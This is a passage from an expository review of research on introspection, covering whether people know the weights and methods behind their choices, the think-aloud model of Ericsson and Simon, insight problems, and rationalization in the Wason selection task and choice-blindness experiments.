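Here a and b are the two options' scores on an attribute and w is its weight, so D is the difference between the options' total values. β measures how consistently she follows her weights. If D is zero, she is equally likely to take either option, and as D grows, her chance of taking A rises towards 100%. In the earlier example, the large home had a total value of 0.715 and the small one 0.48, so D is 0.235. A chooser with a β of 10 would take the large home 91% of the time, and one with a β of 1 would do so 56% of the time.

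The same formula can be written as ln(P/(1 − P)) = βD, which lets a researcher start from the choices. Suppose a house-hunter, Clara, chooses many times between homes that differ on only one attribute, where one home scores 1 and the other 0. D is then the weight of that attribute.

| Attribute | How often Clara takes the better home | ln(P/(1 − P)) | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
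| Size | 88% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Kitchen | 73% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Quiet street | 62% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| View | 50% | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The researcher can estimate only β multiplied by each weight from the choices, so she has to fix the scale. Here β is 2, which makes Clara's largest weight 1. Her reported weights correlate .80 with the fitted ones. She knows that size mattered most and the view least, but she wrongly puts the quiet street ahead of the kitchen. Her report implies that she would usually choose a home with the worst kitchen on the quietest street over one with the best kitchen on the noisiest street, but she would actually choose the one with the best kitchen 62% of the time.

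In real studies all the attributes vary at once, and a computer searches for the weights that make a person's whole series of choices most probable. Morris and colleagues had each person make 100 choices because simulations showed that measuring one person's weights accurately takes a large number.

### Experts and their hundred points

Early researchers mostly asked people to rate cases one at a time. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two young stockbrokers rate 128 invented companies on how strongly they would recommend the stock. The first broker had helped to choose 11 factors, such as dividend yield and the trend in quarterly earnings, as the fewest he could comfortably base a recommendation on. Each factor had only two values, such as up or down. The brokers spent nine or ten hours on the ratings at home, then each divided 100 points among the factors by how much he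 felt each one had influenced him.

Only six of the 11 factors had a significant effect of their own on the first broker's ratings, although he had given an elaborate reason for including each one. The brokers thought their approaches were similar, but their ratings correlated only .32.

How well the two brokers knew their weights depended on how Slovic measured importance. When he used the amount by which a factor shifted the average rating, the points the first broker had given each factor were extremely close to the truth, and the second broker's were less so. When he used the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explained, both brokers were far off. The second measure depends on the square of the shift. If one factor moves the ratings by three points and another by one, a broker who gives them 75 and 25 points is exactly right on the first measure, but on the second the right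 points are 90 and 10. Slovic suggested that anyone who expects experts to have some insight should prefer the first measure. That may be sensible, but a researcher who picks a measure for that reason can't then use the results as evidence that experts have insight.

Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed research on judgment in 1971. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) cites their review as one of the sources for the widely accepted finding that people have poor insight into how they weigh information. Most of the evidence came from comparing the weights fitted by regression with the weights people stated, such as the brokers' points. Researchers also repeatedly found that people claimed to use more features than the regressions showed.

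Beckstead's paper gives a reason to doubt the second finding. Researchers often counted a feature as used only if its weight was statistically significant, which depends partly on how many cases the person judged. In a 1978 study, seven expert livestock judges rated 128 written descriptions of breeding pigs and appeared to use 10.1 of the 11 characteristics on average. When the same judges rated eight photographs twice each, they appeared to use 0.9. Many of the characteristics were more strongly related to the ratings of the photographs than to those of the descriptions, but 16 ratings were too few for these relationships to be significant. A judge who said he considered five characteristics in the photographs would have seemed to be exaggerating.

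People also did better when they only had to recognise their weights. Reilly and Doherty showed each student several sets of fitted weights, including the student's own. In the first study, 7 of 11 students picked their own set, and in the second, 35 of 77 did. Reilly and Doherty suggested that people may have insight they don't know how to express. Beckstead objects that the displays showed every non-significant weight as zero, and that most students said they had looked for the zeros. Since the zeros depended on an arbitrary threshold, a different threshold might have produced a different success rate. Still, a student who recognised her own zeros must have had some idea of which features she had largely ignored.

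### Choosing a school

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, cite a typical range of .40 to .70 for correlations between weights measured in different ways, such as by asking people and by fitting a model to their choices. This range is only a rough benchmark for self-knowledge, because most of the studies behind it were designed to compare methods. The same person can also give different answers about her weights when asked in two different ways.

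In Cash and Oppenheimer's four studies, people made 14 choices, each among three invented high schools that differed on seven or eight attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. For each attribute, Cash and Oppenheimer correlated these stated weights with the weights fitted to people's choices. The correlations averaged .52 in a general sample of 191 people and .54 among 202 parents of high-school-age children, so parents were about as accurate as the general sample. When some of the attributes were non-academic, such as crime rate, the average was .48. In the last study, most of the 998 participants also saw an overall grade for each school. The grade did not help them report their weights more accurately, and the average was .47. People also gave the grade more weight than they said they did.

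Cash and Oppenheimer simulated choosers who followed the participants' stated weights exactly, to see what perfect self-knowledge would look like. The simulated choosers' correlations averaged between .69 and .79, well above the participants' own. But the simulated choosers always took the school with the highest total, while real people are less consistent. Inconsistency makes the weights harder to recover, so part of the gap may come from inconsistent choices by people who knew their weights.

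The weights parents said they used implied a different school from the fitted weights in 16% to 21% of choices.

### Homes and films

Morris and colleagues analysed the choices of 723 people. In two of their studies, people chose between invented homes. In the third, people chose between real films that varied on qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, then had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, to discourage them from clicking through.

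Afterwards, they reported how much each of the nine attributes had mattered. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and said how well each described what they had done. The shortcuts were basing the choice on a single attribute, counting some attributes equally and ignoring the rest, and noticing which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. People can combine some of these shortcuts, so there are six possible methods, including weighing and adding all the attributes without a shortcut.

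| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation of reported and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| The same, for each person's top three attributes only | .71 | .80 | .42 |
| Named the fully correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

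People's knowledge of their weights is the impressive part. About half the people choosing homes used only one attribute and could get a correlation of 1.0 just by naming it, but leaving them out lowered the average correlations only slightly. The correlations for homes also stayed high among the attributes that mattered most, so people were not scoring well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored. Films were harder. Only 15% of people used a single attribute for them, and real films with good plots may also tend to have good dialogue, which would make it harder to tell from someone's choices which quality she cared about.

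People knew less about their methods. Participants named the correct one two to three times as often as they would have by guessing at random, which would be right a sixth of the time. But random guessing is an easy standard to beat. About 40% of participants used full weighing and adding, so about 40% would have been right if everyone had claimed to use it. The actual figure across the three studies was 39%. People did know something about their methods, because those who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who had not.

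These correlations look much higher than the ones for schools, but the two teams calculated different things. Morris and colleagues tested whether the attributes that Clara says mattered most to her really did. Cash and Oppenheimer tested whether people who report weighting graduation rates more heavily than other people really do. Suppose everyone cares twice as much about size as about the kitchen, and everyone says so. Each person's own correlation will be high, but there will be no correlation across people, because nobody differs. A general belief about what matters in a home can therefore raise the first kind of correlation but not the second. Cash and Oppenheimer concluded that people lack knowledge of their weights, but a correlation of about .5 across people is evidence that they know something about how they differ from others.

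### Observers and experts

General beliefs about homes and films could have produced some of the participants' accuracy. Correlations for Morris and colleagues' paid observers averaged about .63 for homes and .32 for films, compared with .80 and .57 for the participants. Participants were also between 24% and 35% more likely than observers to name the correct method. So observers can learn a good deal about a person's weights from her choices, but not as much as she knows herself.

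The participant's extra knowledge could still come from private beliefs, such as a Manhattanite's belief that she is unusually willing to give up space for location. Morris and colleagues reasoned that observers who resembled their participant demographically would be more likely to share such beliefs and should therefore do better, but these observers did no better. This rules out only beliefs that vary with traits like age and sex. A woman might hate traffic because she grew up beside a motorway, for example, which most women her age did not. A participant could also report her weights accurately by saying what she likes, without remembering how she chose. Nisbett and Wilson's check for stockbrokers, asking for the weights beforehand, would test this, but Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards.

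They also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. The scientists predicted an average correlation of .44 between reported and fitted weights. Only three predicted .80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at .32. Yet the group predicted, on average, that 36% of people would name the correct method, which was almost exactly right. The scientists' forecast for the weights is close to the bottom of the range that Cash and Oppenheimer cite, so they may have been relying on the older research.

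### Why the older studies may have underestimated people

Suppose Clara chooses between two homes by counting which one wins on more attributes, whereas studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs the attributes and adds them up. She cares equally about size, kitchen and quiet. Home A scores 0.8 higher than home B on size but 0.1 lower on both kitchen and quiet. She takes B because it wins on two of the three attributes. Someone who added the attributes with equal weights would take A, which leads by 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6. A weighing-and-adding model can explain Clara's choice only by giving size less than a quarter of the weight of each of the other attributes, or by treating the choice as a lapse. If she then says that all three mattered equally, a researcher using this model will count her accurate report as a mistake.

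This problem can't explain every poor result. Each factor in Slovic's study had only two values, so the brokers could not confuse small differences with large ones. But most participants in the newer studies used some kind of shortcut, and if earlier participants did too, researchers probably marked some accurate reports as wrong.

### How far the newer result extends

Morris and colleagues' participants had several advantages. A table listed and labeled the attributes, so participants didn't have to work out what might have influenced them. The researchers also told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which people rarely do when looking for somewhere to live, but didn't tell them they would have to report it. The researchers excluded roughly a fifth of recruits, for reasons such as failing comprehension questions or admitting to inattention. The researchers acknowledge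 that influences may be harder to notice when nobody has listed them, and that people may be less accurate or less honest about social choices, where some influences are embarrassing.

But a table does not guarantee accuracy, because Cash and Oppenheimer's participants also chose from labelled attributes. Making 100 choices could help people notice their habits or let them choose without thinking.

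Accuracy also varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues could not find out why. They measured attention, reasoning ability, experience with homes or films, and how introspective people considered themselves, among other things, but none of these reliably predicted accuracy. The differences may be partly noise, since each person's score depends on only nine attributes. Testing the same people twice would show how much of the variation is stable. Until someone does that, a person's belief that she understands her own choices is no reason to trust her account more than anyone else's.

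### Why the pessimists of 1977 can also be right

Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked about influences that people did not intend to consider, such as the position of a pair of stockings, whereas Morris and colleagues asked about the attributes people were deliberately comparing. Someone can know that she put size first and still not know that one home seemed larger because she had just looked at a tiny one. The newer studies did not test whether people notice effects of that kind. For example, the researchers randomised which home appeared on which side and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time, but they did not ask the remaining participants whether position had influenced them.

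Nisbett and Wilson's theory also predicts that people will be accurate when the real influences are noticeable and plausible, as labelled attributes are. It less easily explains why participants were more accurate than their observers, unless the participants used private knowledge, a possibility Nisbett and Wilson had allowed for.

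## What people can report while they are thinking

The people who chose between homes reported their weights after 100 choices, when they had probably forgotten most of what they had thought while choosing. Someone who thinks aloud while working has much less to remember. In 1980 Ericsson and Simon tried to predict what such a person can report accurately, using a simple model of memory that most cognitive psychologists of the time could accept.

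### From memory to speech

In the model, short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, about four familiar items at once, and new items push out old ones. Long-term memory holds far more, but Ericsson and Simon estimated that storing a new item there takes eight to ten seconds. A person can report what is in short-term memory now, and what was there earlier if it reached long-term memory and she can find it again. She can't report anything that was never in short-term memory.

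A lot of mental work never reaches short-term memory. An adult who adds 3 and 4 attends to the two numbers and to the 7, but the 7 comes straight from long-term memory, with no steps for her to describe. Recalling her mother's maiden name usually works the same way. But if the name won't come and she tries one cue after another, the cues pass through short-term memory and she can report them.

Each step that people can report lasts a second or two, much less than the time needed to store it in memory. Many steps are therefore lost soon after they happen. People who are asked about them later may infer what they must have thought, redo the task and describe the new attempt, or say how such tasks ought to be done. In an experiment by Rommetveit and Kvale, a boy playing a wheel of fortune had learned to tell from a pattern whether he was about to win. When the experimenters asked how the winning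 and losing patterns differed, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave an incorrect description.

Ericsson and Simon most trusted concurrent reports, which people give while they are thinking. Next, they trusted retrospective reports given immediately after a short task, when people were asked to say everything they remembered.

### A multiplication spoken aloud

People asked to think aloud often assume that they should explain themselves to the experimenter. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend correcting this assumption with warm-up problems such as 24 × 36, and they list typical fragments of what people say.

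| Fragment | Likely calculation |
|---|---|
| "carry the 2" | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| "fourteen" | 6 × 2 = 12, plus the 2 |
| "one forty four" | 24 × 6 = 144 |
| "let's see" | None |
| "seven twenty" | 24 × 30 = 720 |

Adding 144 and 720 gives the answer, 864.

The fragments rule out some methods. If she had noticed that 24 and 36 are both 6 away from 30 and subtracted 36 from 900, she would have had no reason to say "one forty four". But she might have multiplied 36 by 4 and then by 20, instead of 24 by 6 and then by 30. By coincidence, both methods produce the same carries and partial products, so she could have said exactly the same words.

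If a person multiplying aloud had also said "six twos are twelve", a listener would know which method she used. According to the model, she could have said this because she was attending to those digits, but she could not have said how she knew that six fours are 24. People who are busy with a problem leave out much of what they could say, so researchers work out beforehand the different ways someone could solve it, then check which of them fit the fragments the person says. Researchers can rely more on what a person says than on what she leaves out.

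### Saying a thought and explaining it

Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalization. At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person only has to voice it, as with "one forty four". At Level 2, she has to find words for something she was thinking in another form, such as the position of a puzzle piece. This may slow her down, but it should not change what she thinks next. At Level 3, she has to do extra thinking to speak, which can change the rest of her reasoning. She may have to pick out thoughts of one kind, as drivers do when a researcher asks them to name every hazard they see, or come up with a reason for what she did.

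Early experiments mostly supported these predictions. Karpf gave people problems in which they had to discover which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, marked the right answer. The 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while searching for proofs in logic with 64 who worked silently. Both groups tried essentially the same steps about equally often, including those that led nowhere. Comparing steps is a more direct test than counting correct answers, because people can reach the same answer in different ways. But with only seven people thinking aloud, the study could have missed moderate differences.

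Researchers later pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while working with people who did the same tasks silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than silent people. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down. The model predicts no delay at Level 1, so either most of these tasks required people to put some thoughts into words or the prediction is slightly wrong.

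In an experiment by Gagné and Smith, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Those who had to give a reason for every move later solved a harder version faster and in fewer moves. The benefit seemed to come from looking for reasons. Wilder and Harvey then found that people who stated their reasons silently also needed fewer moves, so speaking aloud was not what had helped.

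Explaining can also change a judgment without improving it. In a study by Baranowski, psychologists made two series of clinical judgments, and some of them had to explain their judgments during the second. Weights fitted to the first series predicted the second less well for the psychologists who explained than for those who stayed silent. A recruiter who has to justify each score may therefore start to weigh applications differently, and an accurate report of her new weights would not describe how she used to score.

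*Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) describes an experiment in which people tasted several strawberry jams. Those who only rated the jams agreed quite well with expert tasters, while those who first wrote down their reasons hardly agreed with the experts. The written reasons strongly predicted the ratings that followed, so they would have seemed accurate if checked against those ratings. But writing the reasons had probably helped to produce the ratings.

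### Whether the words fit the behaviour

Ericsson and Simon could find only one study claiming that concurrent reports contradicted behaviour, by Verplanck and Oskamp. People sorted illustrated cards into two piles and stated the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put the card in the right pile on 71.8% of trials but stated a correct or related rule on only 48.4%. They seemed to know more about how to sort the cards than they could say.

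Dulany and O'Connell pointed out that people who don't know the rule will still choose the right pile half the time. Someone who knows the answer on a share k of the trials and guesses on the rest will be right on k + (1 − k)/2 of all trials. For this to equal the observed 71.8%, k must be 43.6%, close to the share of trials on which people stated the rule. When the experimenters rewarded correct rules instead, people stated one on 92.8% of trials but sorted correctly on only 76.8%. The pictures were ambiguous, however, and people who were told the rules made just as many mistakes.

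People put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This does not necessarily show that they reported their thinking accurately, because anyone can announce a rule and then follow it, whatever they were thinking before. In another experiment, people gave their reasons after placing each card, and the reasons fitted the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But they could see where the card was and could have thought of a reason to match.

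The timing of a report is better evidence. DeNike asked people to write down their thoughts while he rewarded them for saying certain kinds of words, and their behaviour changed on the trial when they first wrote the correct hypothesis about the rewards. Kennedy found that the change came slightly earlier, when people were trying out their hypotheses but were not yet confident of them. None of the checks in the 1980 review used eye movements, which could have shown that people looked at something they never mentioned.

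Accurate reports may still be incomplete. In a study by Wilson, people learned a concept, wrote down their rule and sorted a set of examples. A week later, they sorted the examples again using only the written rule, and strangers did the same. People's second sorting agreed more closely with the strangers' than with their own first one. The differences were small, but people had evidently left something they knew out of the written rule.

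Hurlburt, who used a beeper to sample people's experiences, thought that talking leaves out much of what people experience. His participants sometimes took 30 minutes to describe one second of experience, and they often reported several things happening at once, such as an image alongside words. He concluded that thinking aloud could not adequately capture even verbal thought. This is a serious objection to using think-aloud reports to study what thinking is like, but it matters less for studying how a person multiplied two numbers, unless images helped them do it.

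### Steps that disappear with practice

Anna, the recruiter, might consciously compare dates to find a gap in the first application she reads, but after a few thousand she may see the gap without consciously comparing them. According to the model, a practised process runs without putting its intermediate results into short-term memory, so the person can no longer report the steps. The process also typically becomes about ten times faster.

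In Dean and Martin's experiment, people learned to associate pairs of items. Many used a linking item from an earlier list to remember a pair, and could say so. After ten extra rounds of practice, people reported fewer of these links. People questioned at the end of a long experiment may therefore be unable to report steps they could have described at the beginning. They may also describe the method they started with, even if they did the last trials differently.

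Ericsson and Simon report that experts who think aloud mention a great deal of planning, evaluation and reasoning, so if practice removes steps that people could otherwise report, it may remove only some of them. De Groot noticed that chess grandmasters tended not to mention what had led them directly to a move. A grandmaster can explain how she compared two moves, but may be unable to say why those two stood out from the thirty or so legal moves.

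### Problems that people solve suddenly

Water lilies on a lake double in area every day and take 60 days to cover it. On which day do they cover half the lake? Psychologists call this an insight problem because people tend to get stuck and then suddenly see the answer, which is day 59, the day before the lake is fully covered.

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked students to solve insight problems like this one and school algebra problems. Before starting, the students ranked five problems of each kind by how likely they were to solve them. While working, they marked how close they felt to the solution every 15 seconds, on a line from cold to hot. Their ratings tended to climb during the last minute before a correct answer on the algebra problems, but stayed low on the insight problems until the answer came.

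The students' rankings correlated .40 with their success on the algebra problems and .08 on the insight problems. When a student solved one of two algebra problems and failed the other, she had ranked them in the right order about 70% of the time. For insight problems the figure was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Students expected to solve 59% of the insight problems and solved 34%.

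Metcalfe and Wiebe also ranked the problems by how many students had solved them. This ranking correlated .60 with a student's success on algebra and .77 on insight problems, much better than the student's own predictions did. They concluded that students had no privileged knowledge of which problems they would solve. The ranking is a harder standard than the usual comparison with an observer, because it came from actual results, which an observer predicting in advance would not have. But students would also have predicted their own results better if they had correctly guessed which problems most people find hard.

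The ratings of closeness separated the two kinds of problem less clearly. The correlation was about .35, so when a student had solved one problem of each kind, her ratings rose more steeply on the algebra problem about two-thirds of the time. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), 51 people watched 32 short videos of magic tricks and tried to work out how each was done. Their ratings followed the same pattern whether or not they said the solution had come by insight. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier result, because Metcalfe and Wiebe had classified the problems, whereas the people watching the tricks classified their own solutions.

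People who can't feel a solution coming may not be missing any hidden steps. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, Kiyokawa and Dienes describe one view that insight depends on special processes outside awareness, and another that people solve insight problems the same way as any others. Supporters of either view can cite Helen Durkin, who had people think aloud while working on puzzles in 1937. Ericsson and Simon quote her conclusion that a sudden insight "can always be found to have developed gradually", while Schooler and colleagues quote her observation that people usually fell silent just before one.

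Other evidence suggests that unnoticed information can help people solve problems. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) cite three experiments in which Hattori, Sloman and Orita presented clues below the threshold of awareness. The clues helped people solve insight problems, in some cases increasing success fivefold. This fits the rule that people can't report what they never attended to, but it also means that a complete record of what they attended to wouldn't explain how they found the answer.

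If insight relies on processes that people can't put into words, talking might interfere with it. Schooler and colleagues gave students six insight problems and interrupted them two minutes into each one. During the interruption, some students wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem, and others did a crossword. The writers solved 35.6% of the problems and the crossword group solved 45.8%. In a second experiment, the writers solved 37.3%, the crossword group 47.5%, and a third group that worked without interruption 51.2%. The crossword group did no better than the uninterrupted group, so its advantage over the writers did not come from having a rest.

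Writing down strategies is closer to explaining than to thinking aloud, so this result doesn't contradict the model. It is also unclear whether the writing itself caused students to solve fewer problems. In the first experiment, the writers had solved 15.3% of the problems before they began writing each report, compared with 21.7% for the crossword group. That early gap could be due to chance, or the students may have worked differently because they knew they would have to describe their strategies.

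The next two experiments pose a bigger problem for Ericsson and Simon. Students simply thought aloud, without having to explain anything, and still solved fewer insight problems. Talking did not affect their success on other problems. Schooler and colleagues suggest that people who talk concentrate on what they can easily say and neglect searching their memory for a new approach. They also found a hint of the effect in an older study that Ericsson and Simon had cited as showing no harm. People in that study solved 24% of the problems while thinking aloud and 44% while silent, but these figures came from separate experiments that differed in other ways.

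The average effect of −.03 across 94 studies makes it unlikely that thinking aloud generally impairs performance. Insight could still be an exception, since a few studies with a moderate effect would hardly change the average. Researchers therefore have good reason to use the method to study ordinary calculation or planning, but they need a silent comparison group when studying insight.

### How far the two sides disagreed

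Three years before Ericsson and Simon published their model, Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have no direct access to their mental processes. But they granted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that this was almost exactly what people could report under their own model. The main difference was that Ericsson and Simon also included some awareness of processes as they happen. But even a good think-aloud protocol consists mostly of results, such as "one forty four", from which a researcher infers the process.

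Ericsson and Simon blamed the failures of introspection reported in 1977 on the questions. Many came too late, when the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory. Some supplied enough background for people to answer without remembering anything. For example, an experimenter would tell a man that he had taken more electric shock than average and ask him why. Others were about something that had never been in memory. A reader who has seen only one version of a story can't remember how another version would have affected her, and nobody can remember why they behaved differently from people in another group.

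The last point is correct, but Nisbett and Wilson could accept it. They claimed that people don't observe what influences them, and Ericsson and Simon's model explains why. The two sides disagreed more about what this meant for the use of verbal reports. Nisbett and Wilson's results made psychologists wary of such reports in general, whereas Ericsson and Simon wanted to use them routinely as evidence about the order of people's thoughts.

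Delay is a weaker explanation for these errors. The shoppers had only just chosen their stockings when they denied that position had affected their choice, and Maier questioned people immediately about the swinging cord, which was his hint. Ericsson and Simon replied that everyone in Maier's study who described the solution as having more than one step mentioned the hint. Those who saw the answer all at once did not, perhaps because the hint had been in short-term memory too briefly, or not at all.

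That reply shows a difficulty with the model. Unless researchers measure attention separately, the model can explain both a report, because the person must have attended to the thought, and a missing report, because the thought may have vanished too quickly. Its predictions that practice should make reports sparser and that explaining one's thoughts should change performance are easier to disprove, and both have held up fairly well. But Ericsson and Simon acknowledged that the studies in the 1977 review contained little evidence of what people had attended to, and that they could only speculate until someone collected it.

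## How people account for their answers to logic problems

With a logic problem, researchers can work out what answer a person's stated reasoning would lead to and compare it with the answer she gave. They have often used the four-card selection task, which the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s.

### Four cards and a rule

Four cards lie on a table showing A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must a person turn over to test the rule "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other"?

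She should turn over the A and the 7. Only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule, so she has to check what is behind the A and whether there is an A behind the 7. Nothing behind the 3 could break the rule, because other letters can also be paired with a 3. The D can be paired with any number.

Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, report that only five of the first 128 students to try a version of Wason's selection task got it right. Of all 128, 46% chose the equivalents of the A and the 3, and 33% chose only the A. Wason also found it hard to talk people out of their answers. Even after they had turned over the 7 and found an A, some insisted they had not needed to turn it.

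People do better when someone else draws the inference for them. Evans's *Deductive Reasoning* summarises experiments that used a rule that any card with a certain letter must have a certain number. About 60% of people agreed that a card without that number can't have that letter, but few people think of using this inference to test the rule.

Wason first suggested that people were trying to prove the rule true, and so looked for an A paired with a 3. Jonathan Evans, who worked with Wason, tested this idea with J. S. Lynch in 1973 by adding "not" to the rule.

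| Rule | Correct cards | Cards for proving the rule true | Cards mentioned in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then 3 | A, 7 | A, 3 | A, 3 |
| If A, then not 3 | A, 3 | A, 7 | A, 3 |
| If not A, then 3 | D, 7 | D, 3 | A, 3 |
| If not A, then not 3 | D, 3 | D, 7 | A, 3 |

*Relevance and Rationalisation in the Wason Selection Task* (Lucas, 2007) reports that people consistently favoured the cards in the last column, whatever the rule, a tendency psychologists call matching bias. It leads people to the correct answer on the second rule, where most choose the A and the 3, and to the wrong answer on the others.

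Not everyone accepts that the textbook answer is the only sensible one. *From is to ought, and back* explains that Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater treat the rule as a claim about how probable one thing is given another. If As and 3s are both rare in a large pack, turning over a 3 usually reveals more about that claim than turning over a 7. Choosing the 3 may then be reasonable, but the people who chose it did not explain their choice in those terms.

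### Reasons that fit the cards

Wason and Evans (1975) gave people the first two rules in the table and asked them to justify their choices in writing. People tended to choose the A and the 3 both times, but gave opposite reasons. They said they were looking for an A paired with a 3, to prove the rule when it was "if A, then 3" and to disprove it when it was "if A, then not 3".

The second explanation is logically correct, but someone who understood that she needed to look for a counterexample should have looked for one with the first rule too, and chosen the A and the 7. Wason and Evans concluded that people had picked the cards through an unconscious tendency to match and rationalized their choices afterwards. Evans and Stanovich (2013) count this paper among the origins of dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking.

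The results for these two rules alone do not prove this conclusion. Perhaps the word "not" made people think about counterexamples, and they really did try to prove one rule and disprove the other. Each aim would have led them to choose the A and the 3. The other two rules in the table provide stronger evidence, because neither aim leads to both cards. People still favoured the A and the 3, so something besides their stated aims must have influenced them.

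In *Rationalization in a reasoning task*, Evans and Wason (1976) tested whether people could justify an answer they hadn't worked out themselves. They told each group that a different solution to a reasoning problem was correct and asked people to explain why. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they were given, and were generally very confident in those reasons.

This means that a fluent, confident justification is poor evidence of how someone reached an answer. The result doesn't show that people always invent their reasons afterwards, because these participants had no reasoning of their own to report. The experimenter had also told them that the solution was correct, so they could reasonably and honestly look for an argument in its favour, as a student does when she explains an answer from the back of a textbook.

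People asked to justify their choice of card may reasonably explain why they think it is the right answer, rather than how they arrived at it. Their reasons can be sincere, and even correct, without describing how they chose. Suppose Anna, the recruiter, says that she rejected an applicant because he lacked a required licence, when she had really made up her mind on seeing his photograph. A colleague can still check whether the job requires the licence. Her explanation is misleading only if the colleague takes it as an account of what influenced her.

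Lucas looked for signs of rationalization while people were still working on the cards. If people pick cards quickly and then think up reasons for them, they should spend more time looking at the cards they choose than at those they reject. Evans had found such a difference by asking people to point a computer mouse at the card they were considering, but Maxwell Roberts argued that the pointing itself could have produced it. Lucas tracked eye movements instead, with about 30 people in each experiment. Participants looked longer at the cards they chose, but the difference was small in every experiment.

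In Lucas's think-aloud experiments, people also referred more often to both the visible and the hidden sides of the cards they chose than to those of the cards they rejected. This fits the idea that people were justifying their choices, but they might equally have been thinking more about promising cards before deciding. Lucas acknowledged that Oaksford and Chater's theory could also explain what people said, although she thought Evans's theory best explained her results as a whole.

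### Reasons for choices people did not make

Evans and Wason's participants knew that someone else had supplied the answer. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to make people believe a supplied answer was their own. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the researchers asked people why they had preferred that face. Sometimes they secretly swapped the photographs first, so that people were looking at the face they had rejected.

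*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports that participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps in which the face they had chosen was replaced with another. The researchers call this failure choice blindness. Most people then explained why they preferred a face they hadn't chosen. In one well-known case, a man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons.

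The researchers hoped to learn what confabulated reasons sound like and compare them with reasons for real choices. For the 2006 article, they analysed the explanations of 80 new participants, who had four seconds to study each of 15 pairs of faces. Each participant explained six choices, and the researchers swapped the faces for three of those. Participants noticed 27.5% of the swaps. After removing these and some unusable recordings, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones.

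People sounded no less certain when they explained a choice they hadn't made. They didn't hesitate or laugh noticeably more, and they said just as much. When the experimenter encouraged them to talk for up to a minute, nouns made up 8.9% of their words about real choices and 7.8% of their words about swapped ones. Positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%, respectively. But the researchers made about 50 comparisons of this kind, enough to produce two or three apparently significant differences by chance, and neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005.

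This similarity might mean that people confabulate about their real choices too, but counting words can't show whether a reason is true. If Clara, the house-hunter, correctly remembers choosing a home for its kitchen, she might use much the same words as someone looking at a photograph of the wrong kitchen and describing what is nice about it. The comparison does show that listeners can't rely on vagueness or hesitation to tell when someone is confabulating.

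Choice blindness also occurs with opinions. In a 2012 experiment, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people how far they agreed with moral statements, then secretly reversed some of the statements. Someone who had agreed that it was wrong to risk harming the innocent might now appear to have agreed that it was permissible. People often missed the reversal and gave coherent, detailed arguments for the opposite of the view they had stated.

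These results don't show that every explanation is confabulated, because some participants may have forgotten their choice. If Clara forgets which face she chose and trusts the experimenter to show her the right one, she reasons sensibly from false information. She might have explained her choice accurately if nobody had swapped the faces. But the experimenters asked for reasons immediately after the choice, and someone who has already forgotten which face she preferred is unlikely to remember exactly what she liked about it.

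People might also notice a swap and say nothing, out of politeness or embarrassment. To reduce this problem, the researchers recorded what participants said at the time and interviewed them afterwards. In the 2005 experiment, they also asked people who had reported nothing odd whether they would notice if someone swapped the faces in a study like this one, and 84% said they would. That would be a strange answer from someone who had just noticed a swap and was trying not to embarrass the experimenter.

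### Rejecting one's own argument

Choosing a face requires little reasoning, so these experiments could not show how people would treat their own arguments if they didn't recognise them. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) used choice blindness to test this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They gave 237 people five short logic problems. Such a problem might describe a shop that sells apples and other fruit, where none of the apples are organic. It follows that some of the fruit is not organic, but people may wrongly conclude that none of it is. Participants picked one of five answers to each problem and explained their choice.

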